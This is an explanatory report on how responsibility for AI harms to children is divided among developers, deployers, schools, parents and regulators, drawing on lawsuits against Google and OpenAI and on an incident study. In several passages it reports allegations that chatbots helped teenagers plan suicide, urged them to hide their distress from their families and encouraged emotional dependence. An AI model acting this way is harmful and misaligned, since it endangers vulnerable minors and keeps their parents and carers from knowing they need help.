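# Responsibility gaps when AI harms cross institutional boundaries such as home and school

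## What it means for an AI harm to fall between institutions

A responsibility gap exists when no person or institution properly bears responsibility for a harm, or when nobody had a clear duty to act. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, arguing that nobody can fully predict or control what such a machine will do. For children, the gap often has a more ordinary cause. A child moves through several settings in a day, each with its own rules and people in charge, and the same AI system may be available in all of them. *Responsible AI and Children*, a Canadian policy brief by Grimes, Antle and colleagues (2024), names schools, homes, social services and social media platforms as places where children already deal with AI. It also notes that the United Nations confirmed in 2021 that its Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online. A child's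 rights therefore hold in every setting, but it is much less clear who must secure them in each one.

### The parties and what they control

Most AI products that reach children have a developer and a deployer, which can be the same company. The developer builds the model. It selects the training data, decides what the training rewards and tests how the model fails. The deployer offers the model to users in a product or service, and chooses the audience, the model's standing instructions, the safeguards and the warnings.

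Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides liability, the legal obligation to pay for or repair a harm, among developers, deployers and users. On his account, the developer is responsible for the model's general tendencies and known ways of failing, and the deployer for the application, the audience and the safeguards. Users are responsible for what they ask of the system and for heeding its warnings. His scheme has no separate category for schools or parents. A school that provides a chatbot to its pupils fits best as a deployer, since it chose the audience and configuration, though it may understand little about the underlying model. Hilbert would also assign a share of liability to the user, who may be twelve years old.

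A school usually controls the devices and accounts it issues, the filter on its network and the conduct of its staff. It owes its pupils a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a careful party in its position would expect and could plan for. Parents control the home, the child's own phone and, within limits, the hours the child spends on it. They owe the child care and supervision, and this duty can become stricter once they know of a problem. Hilbert cites a cyberbullying case in which parents had a continuing duty to supervise after they had notice of their child's harmful conduct online.

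App stores and regulators also have a role. App stores control which apps a phone or tablet can easily install, what age rating a parent sees and whether a download needs a parent's approval. Their duties beyond accurate labelling vary from place to place. Regulators control no product directly, but they have a duty to the public to enforce the rules legislatures give them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who rated the developers of general-purpose models "highly" to "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. They also rated governance bodies high, but users and affected people "moderate" at most. These ratings concern broad categories of AI risk, so they are a weak guide to what a particular school or parent should have done in a specific case.

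### Harms that cross settings

A harm crosses settings when the events that cause it, the child who suffers it and the people who could stop it are not all in the same setting. Three patterns are common.

In the first case, a pupil takes a school laptop home and at nine in the evening uses a chatbot on it to talk about feeling worthless. The school chose the laptop and perhaps the account, but its staff have gone home. The parents are in the next room and may assume the school has made the laptop safe. The chatbot's deployer has the conversation on its servers but may know the user only as one of thousands of accounts from a school district. The parents of a 13-year-old girl make a similar allegation in a lawsuit against Google, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026).

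Some students use school technology for personal conversations with AI, but sources differ on how many. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 in the summer of 2025, according to the trade news site K-12 Dive. The press release, Education Writers Association's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, reports that 31% of students had talked with AI for personal reasons on a device, tool or software from their school. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) gives the same 31% as a share of only those students who had personal conversations with AI, which would make the practice much less common, though still more than a few isolated cases.

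Blocking an AI tool at school can also move students' use of it to places the school cannot see. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, found that 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had run into a block on an AI tool at school, and that 59% of those switched to a personal device.

The second pattern starts at home. A pupil uses an app on his own phone to make a sexualised deepfake (an AI-generated sexual image of a real person) of a classmate. He sends it to two friends that evening, and by the first lesson the next day half the year group has seen it. The girl is humiliated at school, but the school controls neither the phone nor the app. The boy's parents could have taken the phone away but cannot recall the image, and the girl's parents have no authority over anyone involved except their daughter. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of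 100 studies of young people and AI, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) report from interviews with teachers that such images spread fast among pupils and are hard to contain. Teachers also described an awkward choice between keeping an image as evidence and deleting it to stop its spread. K-12 Dive reports that 36% of students in the CDT survey knew of a deepfake problem at their school, a figure not limited to sexual images.

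The third pattern involves software that monitors pupils' activity on school accounts or devices. The district gives a vendor access to pupils' accounts, the vendor's system searches what they write and view for signs of danger, and a match sends staff an alert with the pupil's name and the text in question. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell these services to US schools. Twelve advertised round-the-clock monitoring outside school. Only six mentioned a team of people who review the alerts, and two offered a crisis response by their own staff, which could include calling the police.

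Suppose a vendor's system detects something and sends an alert about a pupil at eleven on a Saturday night. The school has the authority to follow it up, but nobody is reading the inbox, and the parents, who are at home with the child, have not been told. The study by O'Daffer and colleagues shows that the scanning runs for longer hours than most schools are open. It cannot show how often cases like this happen, because it recorded what companies advertise and not how quickly anybody responds.

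By contrast, some harms stay inside one institution. For example, a school uses software sold as a detector of AI-written essays, the software wrongly flags a pupil's own work, and the pupil gets a zero. (Saha and colleagues mention a real case in which a detector flagged an autistic teenager's own writing.) The software came from an outside company, and the teacher may have had no say in buying it. But the school chose the tool, applied the result and holds the essay. It can quickly restore the mark, and the parents know whom to contact. The harm would cross settings only if the accusation reached another institution, for example in a record sent to the pupil's next school.

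Most protective work has focused on single settings. Saha and colleagues found many measures aimed at families or classrooms, such as parental controls and teacher guidance, and many technical filters inside products. They found almost no measures aimed at the links between home, school, peers, platforms and services, although the people interviewed in the underlying studies found the risks there the hardest to manage. The review drew on research in human-computer interaction and computer security and included little legal or clinical work, so it may have missed some protections. The finding still fits the three patterns, in which each party may have acted sensibly within its own setting.

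### Four meanings of "responsible"

When a parent, a journalist and a judge ask who is responsible for one of these harms, they may be asking different questions: who deserves blame, who owes an explanation, who owes compensation, or who has a duty to act to prevent or limit further harm.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) draw several of these distinctions in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Blame, which they call culpability, applies to wrongdoing and depends on what a person intended, knew or could control. The duty to explain is less demanding, and most people face it daily when family or colleagues ask why they did something. It is stricter for public bodies such as public school districts, which must justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. The duty to act concerns harms a party must prevent, while blame and explanation concern past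 conduct.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat compensation mainly as one of the purposes of blame, but there is good reason to keep the two apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Most people think he should contribute to the cost, but few would blame him. Someone who hires a car may likewise have to pay towards repairs after an accident that was another driver's fault, because the contract put that risk on the hirer. Public schemes can separate compensation from blame even further. Hilbert notes that the American fund for vaccine injuries makes roughly 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

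An invented case shows that the four do not always go together. A school district lends a laptop to Mia, who is twelve. In August the district checks the chatbot on it, which at that time answers only homework questions. In October a product manager at the company that runs the chatbot switches on health advice for every account, including school accounts, although a colleague has warned her in writing that the feature is unsafe for children. That evening the chatbot advises Mia to stop taking a medicine that her doctor prescribed. Two days later she is in hospital.

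The product manager deserves blame because she knew of the risk and went ahead, but the family's claim for money is against her employer, not her. The district also owes compensation, because it promised in its lending agreement to cover any loss from software on its laptops, whoever is at fault. It deserves no blame, since it checked what it could. Mia's head teacher neither chose the laptop nor signed the agreement, but she owes the parents an account of what the school knew. The district's technician first hears of the matter on Monday morning. He has done nothing wrong and owes nobody money, but he has the most urgent duty to act because he can switch the feature off for the four hundred other pupils who have it.

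A district that proves it was not at fault has settled the question of blame but left three others open. The order of the questions also matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who disagree about what someone's duties were will also disagree about how to judge that person afterwards. Much of the arguing after a harm is about duties that nobody wrote down beforehand.

### The order of the work, and who does it

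Assigning responsibility for a harm that crosses settings takes seven steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. Trace the harm from the model to the child and mark the control points, the steps at which a particular party could have stopped it. In Mia's case they include the October release and the missing notice to the district. This can be slow work: according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI harms are hard to tie to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.
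2. Test each party's disclaimer against the trace. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists disclaimers, terms of service and design choices among the means by which organisations push accountability onto others. Such a text deserves weight only if the party it points to could in fact have acted.
3. Identify the gap. A harm with a culprit whom nobody can reach needs a different remedy from a harm that no party had a duty to prevent.
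4. Choose a rule for deciding who must act.
5. Write the duties party by party. Saha and colleagues warn that safeguards fail when responsibility lands on people without the authority, money or staff to carry it.
6. Connect the parties, so that a warning in one setting reaches somebody who can act in another.
7. Enforce the duties and compensate those whom a breach has harmed.

Hilbert proposes three questions for courts, a shorter list: whether a decision is attributable to a party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility the party should bear. These questions work well for dividing responsibility after a harm has happened. A school district deciding in July which AI systems to switch on in September also needs the middle steps of the longer list.

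The bodies that do this work have very different powers. A legislature can create duties between parties that have no contract with each other, such as a chatbot company and a parent, and can pay for the staff who carry them out, but its rules are general and slow to change. A regulator can investigate and penalise, but only within its field. In the United States, Hilbert observes, agencies for consumer protection, medical devices and employment each have real enforcement tools, but no authority covers the areas between them. The institutes that test AI models, including the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, cannot order a recall or attach conditions to a product's release.

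A school district has no power over the public at large but considerable power over what it buys. It can refuse a product, negotiate contract terms, change how its devices are configured and decide which staff read alerts at weekends. It cannot control a pupil's own phone. A company can act faster than a district because it can change a default setting for every user at once. It also sets its own duties and judges its own compliance, unless somebody outside can check.

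Courts act only on the disputes that people bring to them, often years after the harm, but they can do more than award money. Parents from eight states sued Google in December 2026 without asking for damages, as News 12's *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reports. They want the court to order Google to "eliminate" its Gemini AI from its education products, so their claim is only about a duty to act. If they win, the order would bind only Google, and other companies' chatbots would stay on school laptops until a district, a regulator or another court dealt with them.

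## Tracing a harm from the company to the school and the home

A trace is a dated record of how a harm reached a child and who could have stopped it on the way. It comes first because the parties cannot settle what each of them owed the child until they agree on what happened. Anyone with access to the facts can make a trace, and a spreadsheet is enough. The work has four parts.

1. Write the timeline. Start from the harm and work backwards, with a date for every event. Include things that failed to happen, such as a warning that nobody sent.
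2. List every control point. At each event, ask whether a different choice would have prevented the harm or made it smaller.
3. Name the party that held each control point. This is the party with the power to make the change, which is often not the one closest to the child. A teacher hands out the laptops, but an administrator at the district decides which websites they open.
4. Record what that party knew and what it could change, both as of that date. A company may know about a danger and have every means of removing it, while a parent may be able to take a laptop away and have no reason to.

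Each entry also needs a note of the evidence behind it, because a system log, a contract and an accusation are not equally reliable. Without that note, readers can easily mistake an accusation for a fact.

### The North Carolina lawsuit

In November 2026 a family in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over their 13-year-old daughter's use of AI on a school laptop. Their complaint calls her Emma. The account below is mostly the family's, and no court has tested it.

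Emma's school required her to use a Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's software. BNN Bloomberg reports that the school had blocked both Google's Gemini app and OpenAI's ChatGPT. It had left Google Search open, and Search contains AI features that run on Gemini. AI Overview puts an AI-written summary above the ordinary results, and AI Mode is a tab where the user can hold a conversation. According to PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*, asking a follow-up question to an AI Overview automatically takes the user into AI Mode. A pupil could therefore get from an ordinary search to a chatbot in a step or two, despite the school's blocks. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by lawyers for the family, Emma never went looking for Gemini, which appeared in Search one day.

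Most of the dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a small website's summary of the complaint. Emma began to use AI Mode heavily in December 2025, the month Google released its Gemini 3 Flash model. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The family alleges that these conversations convinced her that she had serious psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide, and included advice on hiding her distress from her parents, siblings and friends. On 13 February she started a Google document titled "Funeral" and returned to it over the following month.

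On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged the document and sent a crisis alert. The school warned the parents that Emma was in "imminent danger", according to the New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). Her mother, who was away from home, logged into the school account and saw her daughter writing a farewell letter. Her father intervened. The parents took Emma for an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and she now has weekly therapy. They say they first learned from the school's warning that she could use Google's AI.

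The table sets the case out by control point. "Alleged" marks a claim by the family that nobody has yet proved.

| When | Control point | Who held it | What that party knew then | What it could change then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Building AI into Search on school laptops | Google | That millions of pupils use Chromebooks | Leave the AI out for pupils, or give schools a switch |
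| Date unclear | Choosing which AI tools pupils can open | School or district | Enough to block two chatbots; unclear whether it knew about AI Mode | Possibly turn off Search; reportedly not AI Mode alone |
| December 2025 | Releasing Gemini 3 Flash | Google | Alleged: that this was its most dangerous model yet | Delay the release, or keep the older model for minors |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | The conversations | Google | Unclear; the full chat records are not public | Steer Emma to help, end the conversations, alert the school |
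| December 2025 to March 2026 | Use of the laptop at home | Parents | That she needed it for school; by their account, not that it offered AI | Ask the school what it gave access to; limit the hours |
| 13 February to 17 March 2026 | Scanning the document | Monitoring company and school | Unclear when the software first detected it | Detect it or raise the alert sooner |
| 17 March 2026 | Acting on the alert | School staff | What the alert contained | Warn the parents, which they did |
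| 17 March 2026 | Stepping in at home | Parents | The school's warning | Open the account and reach her, which they did |

Several entries are marked "unclear", and each could be checked with someone who holds relevant records. Google has the conversations and its pre-release safety tests. The district has its settings and their change history, and the monitoring company should have a log of what its software detected and when. That log matters because the document existed for 32 days before the alert. The words that triggered the alert may have been added late, in which case nobody missed anything. Alternatively, the software may have been slow to scan the file, or an earlier alert may have gone to an inbox that no one opened. These last two explanations would place the lapse with different parties.

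The second row needs the most care because the school could most easily look negligent there. Administrators can switch whole Google apps on or off for particular grades, but according to Slashdot they have complained that Google gave them no way to disable AI Mode and AI Overview. In July 2026, Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids* reported that administrators, parents and users all lacked such a setting. A Google executive said this was because "search and AI are deeply integrated". Google offered no separate switch in November, when it announced that it would turn its other AI tools off by default in schools.

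The family's own lawyer, Andrew Liddell, told reporters that schools should turn Search off and keep it off until Google removes AI Mode or makes it safe for every student. If Emma's district had that option in December 2025, it had some control, but using it would have meant taking web search away from every pupil. The record should therefore include that drawback along with the district's power to act.

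### Google's response and the state of the case

Google told reporters that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It also says that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards. Liddell replied that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over and over again". Both accounts could be true, because a safeguard that answers one alarming message with a helpline number may work as designed and still let the user start again a minute later. Tracing the harm requires establishing which safeguards responded, on which dates, and what followed.

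Tracing the harm also has to allow for a dispute over its cause. The family says Emma had no history of mental illness and went into crisis within months of starting to use the AI. Heavy use might have caused her distress or been a sign of distress that was growing for other reasons, or each might have made the other worse. Dated chat records, compared with what teachers, friends and relatives noticed, are the best way to tell which happened. This is partly why it is so important that the family alleges Google suppresses pupils' chats with Gemini so that neither schools nor parents can see them.

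Sources disagree on the filing date, so a timeline of the case needs to cite them. The family's lawyers give 4 November, while Bot Mutiny and BNN Bloomberg report that the suit was filed in a California state court on Monday 2 November. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case moved to federal court in California on Wednesday 4 November, which probably explains the difference. That move is the last reported step, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

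The complaint contains eight claims, covering defective design, failure to warn, negligence, concealment, emotional distress and a breach of California's Companion Chatbot Law. That law took effect in 2026, and the family says Emma's heavy use began in December 2025, so these dates may also determine how much of the conduct the law covers.

The family has sued only Google and Alphabet, not the school district or the company that supplied the monitoring software. Lawyers write a complaint to make a case against the parties they are suing, and they have no duty to list what anyone else might have done. A regulator or district that used this complaint to fill in the table would have detailed entries in the first, third and fourth rows but little in the second and sixth.

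### What 1,331 incidents add

One case cannot show where such harms usually arise. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed somebody under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the incident monitor of the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries; 141 from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies; and 47 from the AI Incident Database. An incident qualified if AI played a material part in it, a child was among those affected, and the report had enough detail to classify.

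Two researchers classified each incident separately and then settled their disagreements. They assigned each incident a single main failure, which they defined as the mechanism most directly involved in the harm. The main failures fall into four families.

| Family of failures | Incidents | Share | Largest type within it | Who can intervene, according to Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
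| Deployment and organisation | 779 | 59% | Use that violates the norms of its setting (398) | Whoever designs the product, the institution that deploys it, and rule-makers |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) | Platforms, through controls on their users |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) | Developers |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information | Developers and deployers |

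Some of the 779 incidents in the top row involve design choices made by companies, so the row is not a count of failures by schools and parents. In 146 of them, a product invited too much trust, often by seeming human. The row also includes a 2023 case in which Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues did not record which company or institution was involved in each incident. The last column of the table is therefore their reasoning about who could act, and the counts do not show how often each party failed.

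In about 85% of the incidents, the main failure was something other than the model's own behaviour, so even thorough testing before release would leave most of the recorded problems in place. Jiao and colleagues give the example of a model that passes every standard test and then causes serious harm because a school deploys it without settings suited to children's ages.

### Three cases with three different control points

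Jiao and colleagues examine three incidents in detail. In the first, in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils at a secondary school used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which spread through messaging groups. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so no age check or parental control on their accounts could have protected them. The decisive control point was the image tool, which could have blocked sexual images of identifiable children or required proof of consent from the person shown.

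In the second case, a 14-year-old boy in the United States spent months in a close relationship with a character on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. He died by suicide in 2024. The researchers classify the main failure as a design that encouraged emotional over-reliance, and note that the service did not direct him to crisis help when he showed signs of self-harm. They also observe that no single reply had to break a rule, so a filter that checks messages one at a time can pass them all and miss the effect of the whole conversation on a child. They therefore recommend judging whole sessions, giving guardians some view of them, and requiring an alert when there are signs of danger.

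The third case happened in 2025 at a high school near Baltimore. A weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Such errors are common with this software. This one became serious because no person had to confirm the detection before armed officers responded, and the school was the party that could have added that step.

None of these remedies would have worked in the other cases. A block on fake nude images does not help a boy who is confiding in a chatbot. Letting parents see conversations would not have helped the girls in Almendralejo, who had no conversation with any AI system. Having a member of staff check the camera image would have helped only the student in Baltimore. A single law written with one of these incidents in mind would not protect the children in the other two.

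Emma's case shares something with all three. The alleged failings of the conversations resemble those at Character.AI, and the company chose to put AI into Search before the family made any decision. The school's procedure seems to have worked when it was needed, unlike in the Baltimore case, where it failed the student.

### What the study cannot show

The incidents come from public reports, which favour sudden, visible harms with a victim, a date and often a lawsuit. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Jiao and colleagues warn that this does not mean sexual images are more common than slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot, which happen in private and rarely produce an event to report. The study could not have counted Emma's months of conversation until 17 March, and perhaps not until her parents sued. The shares in the table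 describe only what reached the public collections, mostly through English-language sources, so they cannot be used to calculate a child's risk of harm.

The rule of one main failure per incident also hides other contributing failures. The Baltimore case counts as a failure of reliability and so falls under model behaviour, although the researchers attribute its severity to the procedure around the software. Anyone who read only the totals would attribute that case to the developer. Emma's case would raise the same difficulty, since a coder would have to choose between the model, the way Google placed it in Search, and the design of a product that invites long conversations. The school's part, including the alert, would not be counted.

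Agreement between the researchers was moderate. They compared their separate classifications of 150 randomly chosen incidents using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. By convention, firm conclusions need a score above 0.80. Harm categories scored 0.73 and failure modes 0.67, the lowest score that supports even tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call every finding about failures provisional. The researchers disagreed most over whether an incident broke the norms of its setting or a formal rule, and over whether a use was improper or malicious. Both distinctions fall within a single family, so the four family totals are probably more reliable than the counts of particular types.

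### How a trace goes wrong

The most common mistake is to stop at the last person who touched the system. Suppose the counsellor at Emma's school had been in a meeting on 17 March and had read the alert three hours late. An inquiry that ran only from the alert to the counsellor would have found one careless employee and missed the AI in Search, the lack of a switch, three months of conversations and the 32 days in which the document already existed. The counsellor would have become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The district would probably have reminded staff to check their messages, and every other pupil would still have had the chatbot on their laptop.

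A subtler error is to treat later test results as evidence of what the school or Google knew at the time. In July 2026 Common Sense Media published tests in which researchers ran more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds, and both of Google's AI search features did badly on a number of them. Education Week (2026) reports that Google could not replicate many of these results and got better responses in its own testing. Whoever is right, the tests came four months after Emma's crisis, so they cannot show what her school knew in December or what Google knew. The family also relies on testing by the research group KORA, which, according to the complaint, found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately 7% of the time. Those results could be strong evidence about the product, but they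 bear on Google's knowledge at the time of release only if Google had seen them, or similar results of its own, by then.

Being able to log in to a child's school account also doesn't give a parent control over what happens there. Emma's mother logged in on 17 March, so she presumably could have done so on any evening since December. But she had no reason to, and she might have found little, because a parent who can open a child's documents cannot necessarily see her chats. If the family is right about the missing records, the parents could have found the "Funeral" document in February and still not have known that an AI system had any part in it. The trace should record what a login would have shown them and when, and whether anyone had told them there was something to look for.

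Tracing a harm too far back produces a list of parties too long to be useful, because almost any harm has a cause in somebody's earlier decision. A workable test for including a party is whether a different choice by that party would have changed what the child could reach, what the system did, or who heard about the harm. The factory that assembled Emma's Chromebook can be left out under this test. The district should be included, because its decision to buy Chromebooks made it dependent on whatever switches Google chose to provide.

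## Why each party says the harm is not its responsibility

Most parties in a trace have disclaimers, written statements that deny or limit their responsibility for harm in advance. Companies put them in their terms of use and service contracts, and schools put them in their computer rules. Parents seldom have such a document, but they have their own arguments.

### Developers: the terms of use

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a user must be at least 13, and anyone under 18 must have a parent's or guardian's permission. Users must register with accurate information and may not bypass safety measures. They rely on the chatbot's answers at their "sole risk". As far as the law allows, the company caps what it will pay at the greater of $100 or the user's fees for the previous 12 months.

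The age rule works only if the child obeys it, because the terms do not commit OpenAI to checking a user's age or contacting a parent. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also require users under 18 to ask a parent to read the terms with them. A 14-year-old who ignores these rules breaks the agreement, which gives the company a defence without informing the parent. *Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion piece published by the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC, notes that minors could get past most platforms' age limits by entering an older age.

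### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), one of the groups representing them, announced the lawsuit. Their law firm, Edelson PC, sets out their allegations in the *First Amended Complaint*, a revised version of the claim.

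Adam began to use ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. By late autumn he was writing that he was lonely and felt nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. According to his parents, ChatGPT invited him to say more and did not suggest that he see a mental health professional. They allege that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. They also allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him in detail and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family.

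All of this happened in the same product that had helped him with his homework. A parent who looked over his shoulder in September would have seen him using it for geometry.

The parents blame OpenAI's decisions. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation". Their seven claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. They also want changes to the product, including age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

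OpenAI answered in November 2025 with two defences, one of which concerns cause. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that Adam had shown signs of risk before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times. The full chat history could support or weaken that defence.

The other defence is that Adam broke the rules. Futurism quotes the filing, which attributes the harm, to the extent it had a cause, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Gizmodo identifies three alleged violations: he lacked parental permission, used ChatGPT for self-harm, and bypassed its safety measures. Even if he did all three, this is hard to call unforeseeable, because a company that forbids users to bypass its safeguards expects some of them to try. It is also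 odd to hold the self-harm ban against him, since the safeguards are supposed to protect people in crisis. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The case has moved slowly. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated Raine with 11 other cases against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the coordination, which the Raines opposed. In August the assigned judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December.

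A central dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, and OpenAI argues that this law does not cover services. News reports give no trial date for Raine. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October.

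### Deployers: the school decides

A company that puts a model into a product for schools usually has a contract on each side, one with the developer and one with the school. OpenAI has used business terms that forbid a customer to let minors use the service without a parent's consent. The customer must therefore obtain that consent. If the customer sells a homework app, it can write the same duty into its contract with the school, which then sends a form home. Each company in the chain can point to a signed promise from the next, although neither has been in touch with a parent. (Whether a school may consent in the parents' place is a separate legal question.)

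Deployers also hand schools responsibility for configuration. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, a help page for school administrators, explains how to turn AI features on or off in Classroom, Google's software for setting and collecting schoolwork. It lists the features as on by default for users of all ages, and pupils see them if the school has also enabled the Gemini app or a related Google tool. If nobody in a district changes the setting, Google's choice stands, and the contract still treats it as the district's. In November, Google announced a plan to reverse this default, which suggests that it can make the opposite choice just as easily.

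### Schools: off campus, on a private phone

American schools commonly ask pupils and parents to sign an acceptable-use policy, a set of rules for school devices and accounts. It typically bans harmful uses, warns that no filter catches everything and makes the pupil responsible for what happens on the account. It resembles a company's terms of use, but a family can hardly decline it if lessons depend on a school laptop. It also becomes outdated. A parent who signed in August 2025 could not have agreed to an AI feature that appeared in Search that winter.

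Schools also argue that the conduct took place off campus or on a pupil's own phone. The law on how far a school's authority extends off campus is complicated, but the argument is often sound as a claim about practical control. A head teacher cannot stop a boy from making a sexualised deepfake in his bedroom. The argument is much weaker when the pupil uses a school laptop at home, because the school still controls the account and the filter. It is weaker again for a district that has bought round-the-clock monitoring software, because the district has chosen to monitor pupils at night.

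### Families: we did not choose it and could not see it

In the North Carolina case, Emma's parents make both parts of this argument about the laptop her school required. The Florida Attorney General, who is also suing OpenAI, alleges more broadly that minors use ChatGPT "with no parental oversight".

Other families knew their children used the tool but misjudged the risk. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* also covers the case of Charbel Habib of Rabieh, Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026. Mathias started using ChatGPT in 2023, at age 13 or younger, for schoolwork and photo captions. "We were not worried," his father told reporters, according to Focal News. The lawsuit alleges that the conversations later turned to dark philosophy and then to suicide.

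Habib's account shows a weakness in the permission rule. A parent who allows a child to use a homework helper has not agreed to nightly conversations about death, and giving permission does not let the parent see those conversations. OpenAI's terms are written for informed parents, but the parents thought the product was safe because it was so widely used for schoolwork.

### A test for any disclaimer

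Three questions help to judge a disclaimer.

1. Did the party truly lack the power to act?
2. Did it sign the duty away?
3. Does a legal limit stop it?

Only a lack of power removes a moral duty, and even then only if the party did not create its own incapacity.

Whether a party had the power to act is a question of fact. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but a party that cannot stop a harm may still be able to reduce it or warn somebody. Ignorance counts as a lack of power only if the party could not reasonably have found out. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first claim depends on what the gunman typed and what OpenAI's systems could detect. The second is a legal argument and would not show that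 OpenAI was powerless.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI could have acted in Adam Raine's case. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), his parents allege that the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. After they sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive alerts about signs of distress. American courts generally do not accept a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from making improvements. The new controls are still good evidence of what OpenAI was able to build.

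A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still to blame, because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a company that never checks ages cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know the user was a child, and a district that assigned nobody to read weekend alerts cannot excuse itself by saying nobody saw Saturday's alert. Being unable to protect children should excuse a party only if it could not have foreseen that its own choice would leave it unable to do so. Emma's district is a harder case, because it may have had no reason to expect a chatbot inside Search when it chose Chromebooks. If so, it is excused for that year, but the excuse is poor once the district has renewed the contract knowing about the problem.

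A contract can move work and costs between the companies and institutions that sign it, but it doesn't release them from responsibility to the child, who hasn't signed it. A developer may reasonably leave obtaining parental consent to a school, which knows the families, but the developer then has to consider whether the school can do it. If a developer leaves forty configuration choices to a district with one technician, probably nobody will make them.

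Some legal limits forbid an action, such as searching a pupil's private phone without good reason. The school must obey, but it can still call the parents, support the victim and discipline pupils for what they do in class. It would lack the power to act if the law forbade every useful step. Other legal limits only block lawsuits, such as those against online platforms over what their users post. This protection does not make it harder for a platform to remove an image.

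The test concerns moral duty, so a disclaimer that fails it may still be legally valid. Legislators can use such cases to find where the law lets a party do nothing even though it could act.

### The case for disclaimers

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, too many for any company's staff to read their conversations. A school that had to answer for everything on pupils' phones would need to search those phones. If parents had to read everything a 16-year-old types, the teenager would probably switch to a device they did not know about. Unlimited duties push people towards surveillance or towards withdrawing tools that help most pupils.

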